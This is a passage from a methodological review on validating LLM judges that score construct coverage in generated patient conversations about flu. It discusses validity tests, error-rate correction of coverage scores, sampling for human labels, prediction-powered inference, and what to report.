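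The weights can also be hard to interpret. In ordinary conversation, a patient who gives a view on the chance of catching flu is nearly always talking about their own chance. The two answers are then highly correlated, which makes it hard to determine from the regression which one matters. To separate them, a researcher needs replies such as "My husband is bound to catch it", which gives a view of someone else's chance, and "Could I still get it?", which concerns the speaker's own chance but gives no view.

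Pita reports no original data and leaves the demonstration to a later paper. For now, grain calibration is best seen as a way to turn one claim that is hard to test ("the judge measures susceptibility") into several that are easier to test but still have to be tested.

### Comparing the scores with an outside measure

Psychologists often validate a questionnaire by comparing it with other measures. Convergent validity means that its scores correlate with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that its scores correlate less with measures of different constructs. If a scale for fear of flu correlated as strongly with fear of spiders as with other measures of fear of flu, it would probably be measuring general anxiety.

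Batzdorfer and Santagiustina ran both tests in their study of the European AI consultation. Qwen3.5-397B scored each submission from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and emphasis on explainability. The intraclass correlations across five passes ranged from 0.994 to 0.996. The table shows how the scores for 348 submissions correlated with the same stakeholders' survey answers.

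| Model's score for the text | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Explainability | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The correlations on the diagonal measure convergent validity, and they are close to zero for safety and weak for the other two constructs. Discriminant validity is no better, because the rights score correlates almost as strongly with the survey answer on explainability as with the one on rights. With 348 stakeholders, that difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

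Part of the gap arises because the model was asked whether the text talks about safety risks, while stakeholders were asked in the survey how concerned they were about those risks. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then had the model predict the survey answers directly, with a more detailed scale and worked examples, but the correlations were still only 0.05 to 0.16. The gap also differed between groups in a way that random error alone wouldn't produce. Business associations expressed more concern in their submissions than in the survey, by about one point on a standardised scale, while public authorities expressed less.

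The low correlations don't show that the model misread the texts, since human coders might have done no better. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina acknowledge that the survey answers aren't the truth either, because they also depend on wording and context. For the flu patient, the table's layout is the useful part, because a researcher who controls the generator's instructions can build a similar table without a survey.

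### Editing the construct or only the wording

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested judges more directly by editing the text. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the surface and change it when an edit changes the construct. Both tests are necessary because a judge that always answers "yes" passes the first perfectly, and one that changes its verdict after every edit passes the second.

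Chen and colleagues' construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. One model made the edits, a model from a different family checked them, and seven judges from other families gave the verdicts. Three people decided whether each edit had changed the claim, without knowing which sentence was the original. Of 478 pairs, 246 construct edits and 96 surface edits passed. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers set the cut-off between the two verdicts so that at least 90% of surface edits left the verdict unchanged.

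| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| **Should change the verdict** | |
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 45% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | 45% |
| Remove a condition under which the result held | 38% |
| Present one observation as a general property | 36% |
| Widen the population | 30% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 24% |
| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | 21% |
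| **Should leave the verdict unchanged** | |
| Reorder the clauses | 8% |
| Make the style more formal | 5% |
| Change the formatting | 3% |

On average, the judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of surface edits but changed after only 31.9% of construct edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with changed verdicts after 56% of construct edits, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 9%. All seven judges would have looked good if only stability had been tested.

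The 32% probably understates how much the judges detected, because a judge may lower its score after an edit without crossing the cut-off, which counts as no change. All seven were also small or inexpensive models, and overclaiming is a subtle construct, so a stronger judge may do much better on a less subtle one, such as whether a patient expects to catch flu. The ranking of the edits is still informative. All seven judges detected edits that broadened a claim more reliably than edits that made it more certain. Agreement with coders on a random sample would not have shown which changes the judges missed.

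The method transfers easily to the flu patient:

| Original reply | Surface edit: label stays 1 | Construct edit: label becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "I get flu every winter." (susceptibility) | "Every winter, I end up with flu." | "My brother gets flu every winter." |
| "Flu would put me in bed for a month." (severity) | "I'd be in bed for a month if I got flu." | "The jab would put me in bed for a month." |

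The construct edits keep nearly all the original words, so a judge that relies on those words will label them incorrectly. "I never get flu" would not be a construct edit, because the flu codebook also counts a belief in low risk as expressing the construct.

People need to check the edits before anyone uses them. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. The annotators judged that about two-thirds of the first batch of 46 edits had changed what the sentence claimed. Better instructions didn't solve this, but a program that rejected phrases on a fixed list reduced the share to 11%. The annotators still disagreed about the lengthening edits, and Chen and colleagues excluded them.

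### What a comparison of 21 judges adds

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on about 541,000 verdicts at a temperature of zero. The results show that we can learn little about a judge from one good figure. The judges chose between two answers, so the results don't show how well they would label constructs.

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge tested, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with its own earlier verdicts. Yet its choices between the first and second position differed from an even split by 19 percentage points. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar contrast in quality scores. Llama 3 8B scored 300 responses three times each and gave 97% of them the same score every time, but its scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average of nine human raters. The raters correlated with one another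 at 0.97, so disagreement among them can't explain the judge's low correlation with their average.

A judge's agreement with the labels on one task also poorly predicted its agreement on another. Of the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct. Constructs may differ as much as these tasks do, so a judge that agrees with coders on barriers still needs to be tested separately on susceptibility.

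Norman and colleagues most emphasize the gap between raw agreement and kappa, which was 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but this explains only part of it. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one-third, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67 ≈ 0.78, but they report 0.48 for a judge with that raw agreement. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because their raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while kappa includes them. Their advice to report kappa is still sound.

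A judge can get a high agreement figure, even a corrected one, by relying on the wrong cue. Chen and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the human preferences in MT-Bench using only surface features such as length, punctuation and short letter sequences. It matched 67% of the preferences, where guessing would match 50%. The 21 judges clearly did better, matching 79% to 85% on a similar measure, but a judge could score 17 points above chance without considering what the answers say. A researcher can train such a program on the flu labels and report its agreement next to the judge's.

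### The case for agreement as evidence of validity

*Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* (2025) argues that GPT-4o can be a valid coder if researchers build validity into the prompt as they develop it. The paper tested the model on identifying reported speech in diaries, requests for clarification on Reddit, and harm described in complaints to British hospitals. Each task had 1,500 human-labelled texts, 500 for developing the prompt and 1,000 for the final test.

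The researchers looked for evidence of three kinds of validity. Semantic validity means that the words in the prompt convey the intended concept to the model. In the Reddit task, replacing the technical term "other-initiations of repair" with "clarification requests" raised F1 from 0.61 to 0.77. Predictive validity means agreement with the human labels, first on the development texts and then on the test texts. For content validity, they read the model's errors to see whether it had missed or distorted part of the concept.

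The final prompts worked well on two tasks. With the best prompt for reported speech, GPT-4o found 77% of all cases, and 85% of its labels were correct. With one of the prompts for clarification requests, it found 84% of cases, and 72% of its labels were correct. The study reports an F1 of 0.91 for both tasks, but that figure includes performance on the many texts in which the concept was absent. For the concept's presence alone, F1 is about 0.81 for reported speech and 0.78 for clarification requests. For harm, the best weighted kappa was 0.57.

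The result for harm supports both sides. When the researchers read the errors, they saw that GPT-4o often rated how ill the patient was instead of how much harm the staff had caused. Pita worries about this kind of correlate. Changing the prompt did not fully remove it, and the study reports only moderate success. Still, a careful researcher who follows this procedure can detect some wrong reasons without grain calibration.

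However, reading the errors exposes a wrong reason only if that reason causes errors. If every seriously ill patient in the sample had also suffered serious harm from staff, GPT-4o would have made few mistakes and nobody would have noticed the problem. The study's "predictive validity" is also still agreement with human labels. For reported speech, even those labels weren't fully independent of GPT, because the first author assigned them after discussion with colleagues and GPT, and GPT's suggestions led to a change in the codebook. The study warns that this kind of feedback between coder and model could compromise validation.

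The two positions differ most on how to interpret the new name for the Reddit task. The study suggests that "clarification requests" may lead GPT-4o to look for a certain type of question instead of interpreting the whole exchange. The new name could be a better description of the concept, or it could switch the task to something correlated with the concept that is easier to detect. The rise in F1 is consistent with both. Edited pairs could help decide between them, because a judge that only looks for questions should also label "Are you joking?" as a clarification request when the speaker has understood perfectly well.

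Agreement is therefore more convincing for constructs that are visible in the words than for those that must be inferred. The study distinguishes its first two tasks from harm in this way. A patient's barriers to vaccination are mostly visible in the words, but susceptibility often has to be inferred, as the neighbour remark shows.

### When a model wrote the text

In generated conversations, the wrong cue may come from the researcher's own instructions if the generator and the judge share definitions or examples. Suppose the generator's prompt asks for "perceived susceptibility, a belief that you are at risk of catching flu", and the simulated patient says "I believe I'm at risk of catching flu." A judge with the same definition will label the reply correctly, and so will a human coder. Full coverage of the target constructs would then show only that the generator can repeat its instructions.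 High agreement on such replies is also weak evidence that the judge will label less explicit replies correctly.

The echo is a bigger problem if the researcher uses the generator's instructions as gold labels. Chen and colleagues examined text pairs in which the label recorded which version the generator had been asked to write. A program that used only surface features picked the right version in 99.6% of pairs. Even if all the labels were correct, a judge could have matched them without assessing the construct. In the flu example, a word search for "risk", "serious" and "protect" might recover the instructions as well as the judge does.

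Another problem arises when the same model writes the text and judges it. Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which reports that models used as evaluators recognise their own text and rate it more highly. That finding concerns ratings of quality, and the effect on construct labels may be smaller or different. A model that associates a neighbour's illness with personal risk might write "My neighbour had it last year" when asked to express susceptibility, and then label the remark as susceptibility when judging it. The label would match the instruction on every run, although a doctor reading the conversation might see only small talk.

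A simulated patient's answers can be correctly labelled with the target constructs and still be unrealistic. In *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models*, Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play heart failure patients who matched real interviewees in characteristics such as age and gender. They analysed both sets of interviews with the same list of theoretical constructs about behaviour. The themes were strikingly similar, but the structure and tone differed so much that the researchers advised against drawing conclusions about real patients from the simulated ones. Current models are far better than GPT-3.5, but a coverage score still doesn't measure structure or tone.

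### Checks on generated conversations

A researcher who controls the generator can produce texts that express the construct without the features that usually accompany it, or that have those features without the construct. Each of the following checks can reveal whether the judge relies on particular wrong cues, but a judge that passes all of them may still rely on a cue that nobody thought to test.

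**Texts generated without the targets.** The researcher leaves one construct out of the generator's instructions, keeps the doctor's questions the same, and runs the judge as usual. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the judge finds each construct, using invented results for 50 conversations per row.

| Left out of the instructions | Susceptibility | Severity | Benefits | Barriers |
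|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Susceptibility | 70% | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Severity | 94% | 12% | 96% | 98% |

This table works like the one that compares the AI consultation with the survey, with instructions in place of survey answers. The severity result is what a researcher would hope for, because removing the instruction nearly eliminates the label and barely changes the other constructs. Susceptibility is a problem, because the judge still applies the label to 70% of conversations without the instruction, down from 96%, so most of the original labels did not depend on the instruction. The patients may have expressed susceptibility without being asked, or the judge may be applying the label where it doesn't belong. Human coders have to read the labelled replies to find out.

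The researcher can add decoys to the judge's codebook, which are constructs that the generator never received. Distant decoys, such as the belief that illness is a punishment, should almost never appear in the text, so frequent labels for them would suggest that the judge assigns labels too readily. Close decoys test the boundaries between constructs, much as Pita's distinction questions do. A close decoy for susceptibility could be the patient's belief about other people's chance of catching flu, and one for severity could be the belief that the vaccine's side effects are serious. If the judge often assigns both a target and its close decoy to replies where human coders find only one, it isn't separating the two. Adding decoys also changes the prompt, and a close decoy may improve the target labels by giving the judge another label for near misses. The researcher should therefore keep the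 decoys in the final prompt or repeat the validation without them.

A researcher can test whether the judge relies on the construct's name by paraphrasing replies to remove it. For example, "I believe I'm at risk of catching flu" could become "If there's a bug about, I'll get it." If a person confirms that the belief is the same, the label should stay at 1. A lenient judge will pass this test easily, so the researcher also needs to test replies that keep the name but remove the belief, such as "The leaflet had a section on the risk of catching flu." If coverage drops sharply when the researcher paraphrases every reply that uses the codebook's wording, the judge was relying on that wording. The researcher can also make replies repeat less of it by describing the patient's situation and history to the generator instead of giving it the list of constructs.

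A second judge model from a different company is less likely to share the generator's associations. If it gives lower scores, the first judge may have favoured its own text, or the second may simply be stricter. Having both judges score text from two generators separates these explanations.

| | Judged by model A | Judged by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients written by model A | 88% | 78% |
| Patients written by model B | 75% | 77% |

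Coverage averages 82.5% when the models judge their own patients and 76.5% when they judge each other's. The six-point difference can't come from one judge being more lenient overall or one generator being more explicit, because each judge and each generator appears once in both averages. It could still reflect more accurate judging, if a model detects subtle expressions of the belief in its own patients' replies that the other model misses. Human coders can settle this by labelling the replies on which the judges disagree, without knowing which model wrote them. They should also label some replies on which the judges agree, because both models may misread a reply in the same way.

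## How to estimate the judge's errors and correct a coverage score

If people label a sample of the conversations, a researcher can estimate how often the judge is wrong about each construct and use those rates to correct the average coverage score for the whole collection. The correction can't show whether a particular patient's score of 3/4 should be 2/4. It also doesn't remove mistakes that the human labelers share with the judge.

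### Why internal consistency describes the texts

Zhu constructed 210 answers to 15 science questions, and each answer was checked against ten elements. Zhu chose at random which elements each answer contained, and often replaced a missing element with a sentence on the same subject that made a different point. One answer about refrigerators omitted the point that the refrigerant absorbs heat as it evaporates, and said instead that evaporation releases heat into the interior. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly marked that element as missing, but wrongly credited the same answer with mentioning an expansion valve.

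The judge's errors were concentrated in a few questions and checklist lines, which its overall error rates (10.4% for absent elements and 0.1% for present ones) don't show. Of the 85 errors on the 180 usable answers, 46 came from three of the 13 remaining questions, and 25 from five of the 130 checklist lines. Researchers can use a breakdown like this to decide which codebook entries to rewrite first.

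A researcher without gold labels might turn to KR-20 (Kuder-Richardson formula 20), which psychologists use to check whether the items of a test rank people consistently:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) · (1 − Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²)

K is the number of elements, pⱼ is the share of texts in which the judge finds element j, and s² is the variance of the number of elements found per text. Zhu got 0.5223 from the judge's labels and 0.5231 from the error-free labels. Because a perfect judge would also have scored about 0.52, this value does not measure the judge's reliability.

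To see why, suppose two sets of flu conversations both have perfect labels. In the first set, each patient has a 50% chance of expressing each of the four beliefs, independently of the others. The sum in the formula is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the variance of the totals is also 1, so KR-20 is 0. In the second set, half the patients express all four beliefs and half express none. The sum is still 1, but the variance of the totals is 4, so KR-20 is 4/3 × (1 − 1/4) = 1. KR-20 is at its usual minimum in the first set and its maximum in the second because the patients' totals vary more in the second.

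In Zhu's simulations, scores from a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% had a KR-20 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in completeness. On the most varied answers, raising the error rate from 0% to 5% lowered KR-20 by only 0.04. Errors that cluster in the same answers can even raise it. Independent errors at the judge's actual rates would have given a KR-20 of about 0.47, so the near-perfect match between the judge's KR-20 and the error-free value was partly a coincidence. A low KR-20 for coverage may only mean that the generator works, because the totals hardly vary when nearly every patient expresses nearly every belief.

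Other coefficients that need no gold labels have the same problem. With a pass mark of five elements, the judge's pass-or-fail decision was right for 92.8% of the scored answers. The dependability index is easy to mistake for that percentage, but it was 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for the error-free labels. Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the gold labels too and reporting both values. Without gold labels, a researcher can reword the judge's instructions several times and measure how much the labels change, though this doesn't show which labels are right.

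### Correcting a share for known error rates

Let θ be the true share of texts that express a construct, A the judge's false-accept rate and R its false-reject rate. The share p that the judge reports consists of the real cases it finds and the absent ones it wrongly accepts:

p = θ(1 − R) + (1 − θ)A

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − A)/(1 − R − A)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

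Across all 210 of Zhu's answers, 54.5% of the checklist elements are present. A judge with the measured error rates would give a coverage score of 0.545 × 0.999 + 0.455 × 0.104 ≈ 0.592. Correcting this score gives back (0.592 − 0.104)/(1 − 0.001 − 0.104) = 0.488/0.895 ≈ 0.545.

That result is guaranteed because both calculations used the same rates. In practice the rates are estimates. Zhu's 95% interval for the false-accept rate runs from 5.5% to 15.5%, and the formula gives a corrected share of 0.57 at the low end and 0.52 at the high end.

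The raw share is too high when θ is below A/(A + R) and too low when θ is above it. For Zhu's judge, A/(A + R) is 0.99, so the raw share is almost always too high. In Lee and colleagues' main example, the judge accepts 30% of absent cases and rejects 10% of present ones, which gives 0.75. That judge would score a poor generator too high and a very good one too low.

The denominator, 1 − R − A, is called Youden's J and measures how well the judge distinguishes present constructs from absent ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts absent constructs as often as present ones. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the estimates of p and A, by a factor of 1.25 if both error rates are 10% and 3.3 if both are 35%.

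### Error rates for whole conversations

The error rates have to be measured on the same unit as the score. Coverage depends on whether a construct appears anywhere in a conversation, so A must be the share of conversations without the construct in which the judge finds it at least once. In the earlier example with eight constructs, false accepts in 2% of replies raised coverage from 50% to 59% over ten replies. Correcting with A = 2% would lower the 59% only to 58%, while using the per-conversation rate of 18% gives 50%.

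A researcher can't safely calculate the 18% from the 2%, because real errors tend to cluster. The coders therefore need to decide whether each construct appears anywhere in the conversation, either by labelling every reply or by reading the whole conversation and giving one verdict per construct. Error rates measured on ten-reply conversations also don't apply to forty-reply ones.

Each construct needs its own rates as well. The table shows invented results for 400 conversations.

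| Construct | Share found by the judge | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | 80% | 40% | 2% | 69% |
| Severity | 45% | 10% | 10% | 44% |
| Benefits | 90% | 15% | 3% | 91% |
| Barriers | 93% | 10% | 2% | 94% |
| **Average (coverage)** | **77%** | | | **75%** |

The correction barely changes average coverage, but it lowers susceptibility by 11 points. If the researcher pooled the errors over all four constructs, the error rates would be about 20% and 3%. The corrected average would still be 75%, but susceptibility would be 79% and severity 33%, both wrong by about 10 points.

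### Comparing two generators

Suppose half the patients from each of two generators express susceptibility, and the judge misses 5% of those cases. It wrongly marks the belief as present in 5% of the first generator's other conversations, but in 35% of the second's, because the second generator often writes about sick neighbours. The judge's scores are then 50% and 65%. If the researcher measures the error rates only on the first generator and uses them for both, the corrected scores are 50% and 67%. The correction therefore widens the gap between the generators, even though their true shares are equal.

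Lee and colleagues show that researchers can reuse a judge's error rates on new texts if its verdict depends only on whether the text is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. Two judges graded exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen.

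| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put the estimated difference between them further from the truth than the raw labels did. The 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have confidently picked the wrong model. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake but left intervals about 100 points wide, because dividing by a J close to zero magnifies uncertainty.

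Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and checking whether the difference between the two values could be zero. Even if it could, that is not enough to justify using the same error rates for both systems. In the mathematics comparison, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the correction with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other. A researcher comparing two flu generators should therefore have coders label conversations from both.

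### Which conversations to label

To estimate how often the judge misses a construct and how often it finds one that isn't there, human coders have to read conversations with and without the construct, and they should do so without seeing the judge's verdicts. Many researchers would have people check only the labels that the judge assigned, which shows how many of those labels are wrong but isn't enough to estimate either error rate.

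A simple random sample may contain too few conversations that express a construct, or too few that don't. For example, few conversations will lack severity if the generator works well, and few will express an unusual construct. The researcher can then use the judge's labels to sample more of the rarer kind, and weight each sampled conversation by the number of conversations it represents.

Suppose the judge finds severity in 900 of 1,000 conversations. Coders label 50 of those 900 and 50 of the other 100.

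| Judge's verdict | Coders find severity | Coders don't find it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present (900 conversations) | 40 | 10 | 18 |
| Absent (100 conversations) | 5 | 45 | 2 |

With the weights, about 10 × 18 + 45 × 2 = 270 conversations lack severity. The judge wrongly accepts 180 of them, a false-accept rate of 67%. About 730 conversations express severity, and the judge wrongly rejects 10 of them, a false-reject rate of 1.4%. The corrected share is 73%. Without the weights, the false-accept rate would come out as 10/55, or 18%, and the false-reject rate as 5/45, or 11%. The corrected share would then be 102%, which is impossible.

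When the sample is small, chance alone can produce a corrected share below 0% or above 100%. Such a result is still a good reason to check the weights and whether the labelled conversations resemble the rest. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1.

Another way to get conversations without severity is to leave it out of the generator's instructions. These conversations are easy to generate, but coders still have to confirm that severity is absent. The judge's false-accept rate on them may differ from its rate on conversations in which the generator tried to express severity and failed, because a failed attempt is more likely to contain text that comes close to expressing it.

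Lee and colleagues derive how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two kinds. If both error rates are small, the ratio of absent to present cases that gives the narrowest interval is about

(1/p − 1) · √(A/R)

For a judge with Zhu's error rates and an observed share of 0.592, the split is about seven absent cases for each present one. With a larger share of present cases, coders would spend much of their time confirming that the judge almost never misses a construct that is present. The error rates aren't known beforehand, so Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten present and ten absent cases.

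### How uncertain the corrected share is

The uncertainty in a corrected share comes from the conversations that the judge labelled and from the smaller set that people labelled. If n is the number of conversations that the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled conversations without and with the construct, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · A(1 − A)/m₀ + θ² · R(1 − R)/m₁]/(1 − R − A)²

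For severity in the table of 400 conversations, with 50 labelled conversations of each kind, the corrected share is 44%, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points (34% to 53%). A margin calculated from the judge's labels alone would be 5 points. Judging a million more generated conversations would only reduce the margin to 7 points, because the error rates would still come from just 100 human-labelled conversations.

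Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a false-accept rate of 30% and a false-reject rate of 10%. Intervals around the raw share almost always missed the true share, except at a few values of the true share where the two kinds of error cancelled out. Intervals from this formula, adjusted slightly for small samples, contained the true share about 95% of the time.

They also compared the corrected estimate with one that uses only the human labels, assuming the coders read a random sample. When the judge's two error rates are equal, the corrected estimate can have the smaller variance only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the corrected estimate has the smaller variance only when the true share is between 17% and 83%. None of seven judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, though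 GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. If a generator expresses nearly every belief in nearly every conversation, the true share is close to 100%, so 100 human-labelled conversations alone may give a more precise estimate than the corrected one.

The variance formula assumes that the labelled cases are independent, but errors in related texts are often correlated. Treating Zhu's roughly 810 absent elements as independent would give an interval of 8.3% to 12.5% for the false-accept rate. Zhu instead used a bootstrap, drawing 13 questions at random with replacement from the original 13 and recalculating the rate, 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 5.5% to 15.5%, an interval more than twice as wide.

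For the flu study, each draw should take whole conversations, with all their replies and constructs. If the researcher generated 20 conversations for each of 15 patient profiles, each draw should take whole profiles, since a patient with a sick neighbour may mislead the judge in all 20. Fiedler adds that when two systems responded to the same items, each draw should keep the paired responses together. Each draw should also resample the human-labelled set, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the error rates.

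### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without using separate error rates. It starts with the judge's average over all the texts and adds the coders' average minus the judge's average in the labelled sample. Suppose the judge finds severity in 45% of all conversations. In a random sample of 100, the judge finds it in 47% and the coders find it in 44%. The corrected estimate is 45% + (44% − 47%) = 42%.

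A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge contributes:

θ = (coders' share in the sample) + λ · (judge's share overall − judge's share in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The researcher chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, and Fiedler shows that this value is about θ(1 − θ)J/[p(1 − p)]. For severity, with J at 0.8, λ is about 0.8 and the estimate is 44% + 0.8 × (45% − 47%) = 42.4%. As the judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels, whereas the error-rate correction becomes unstable because it divides by J.

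Both versions assume that the labelled conversations are a random sample of the ones to be scored, or that the researcher has weighted them to match. Reusing old labels for a new generator breaks this assumption. Suppose both of the judge's error rates stay at 10%. With the old generator, 80% of patients express severity and the judge detects it in 74%, so the adjustment is +6 points. With the new generator, 40% express it and the judge detects it in 42%. Adding 6 points gives 48%, which is further from the true 40% than the uncorrected score, while the error-rate formula gives (0.42 − 0.10)/0.80 = 40%. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate formula for this reason.

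That advantage disappears if the new generator also changes the judge's error rates, as in Fiedler's biology test. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead there, though it overestimated the lead by nine to ten points. In mathematics, its estimates were within about one point of the truth. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for researchers who can label a random sample from every generator. The error-rate formula is for researchers who must reuse labels and have evidence that the judge's error rates are stable.

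*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most applications of the method assume earlier labels didn't influence which items people labelled next. A researcher who finds several errors in conversations about sick neighbours and then sends more such conversations to the coders violates this assumption. Newer versions of the method allow some adaptive sampling, but it is simpler to use the extra conversations to improve the codebook and leave them out of the estimate.

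### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead describes a way to test whether a model can replace a human coder. At least three coders label the same 50 to 100 texts. The test then leaves out one coder at a time and compares both that coder and the model with the remaining coders.

Suppose three coders label a patient's remark 1, 1 and 0 for susceptibility, and the model labels it 1. If we leave out the third coder, the model agrees with both remaining coders and the third coder agrees with neither, so the model wins. If we leave out the first coder instead, the model and that coder each agree with one of the remaining two, and the tie counts as a win for both.

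The test repeats this for every text, then calculates the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the coder and the share on which the coder does at least as well as the model. The model beats the coder if its share is significantly higher than the coder's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the cost of human labelling, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for testing several coders, the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

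On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. Results varied with the quality that people had rated, so each construct needs its own test. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape.

The basic test can pass a useless judge when one label is very common. Suppose 95 of 100 conversations express benefits, three expert coders label all 100 correctly, and the judge always answers "yes". The judge ties with each coder on 95 conversations and loses on the other five. Each coder's advantage is 0.05, well below the margin of 0.2, so the judge passes although its false-accept rate is 100%. Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in ratings of summaries. People gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral 7B passed on consistency because it also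 gave mostly top scores. Its ratings of the summaries correlated with people's at only 0.12 overall. Calderon and colleagues propose a version of the test that reweights the labels to deal with this imbalance.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that also works when different people label different texts. It repeatedly draws three human labels per text, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by no more than 10%, with allowance for chance. The judge that always answers "yes" would fail, because replacing one of the three labels with its answer would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

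The 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. One image dataset had gold labels, which let Omar and colleagues check the verdicts. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

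Both tests depend on the quality of the coders. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could help a model pass by comparing it with weak coders. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed when the human coders' alpha was below 0.1, so they advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. Neither test can detect errors that the model shares with the coders.

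Passing also doesn't make a coverage score accurate, because a judge as good as a typical coder still makes that coder's mistakes. Even if the judge passes, the researcher needs its error rates or a random labelled sample to correct the score.

### What to report with a coverage score

Zhu and Fiedler each propose a list of what to report when using an LLM judge. The table adapts their advice to coverage scores and adds the details that matter for generated conversations.

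| What to report | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| The codebook, the full prompt and the rule for counting a construct as present | A definition so loose that small talk counts |
| Model version, service, dates, temperature, reasoning effort, number of runs and flip rate | Labels that change when someone repeats the run |
| Number of unusable outputs and how the researcher treated them | Formatting failures recorded as absent constructs, or accuracy that looks too good because the failures were dropped |
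| Number of replies per conversation, and which constructs the other speaker asked about | Coverage that rises because the patient talks more or gets more helpful questions |
| Coverage for each construct, with the number of matching replies | A missing belief hidden by the average, or a construct that depends on one doubtful reply |
| How the researcher chose the labelled conversations, how many had and lacked each construct, and any weights | Error rates that don't apply to the whole collection |
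| The coders' training and their agreement with one another | Gold labels too poor to judge anything by |
| False-accept and false-reject rates per construct for whole conversations | A lenient judge that inflates coverage, or a strict one that lowers it |
| Raw and corrected coverage, the correction method, and intervals that resample whole conversations or profiles | A difference that is smaller than the uncertainty in the judge's error rates |
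| Separate error rates for each generator in a comparison | A lead that comes from the judge's mistakes |
| Results for conversations generated without a construct, and for decoy constructs | A judge that relies on the wrong cue |
| Any internal-consistency coefficient, next to its value on the gold labels | Variety in the texts mistaken for quality in the judge |
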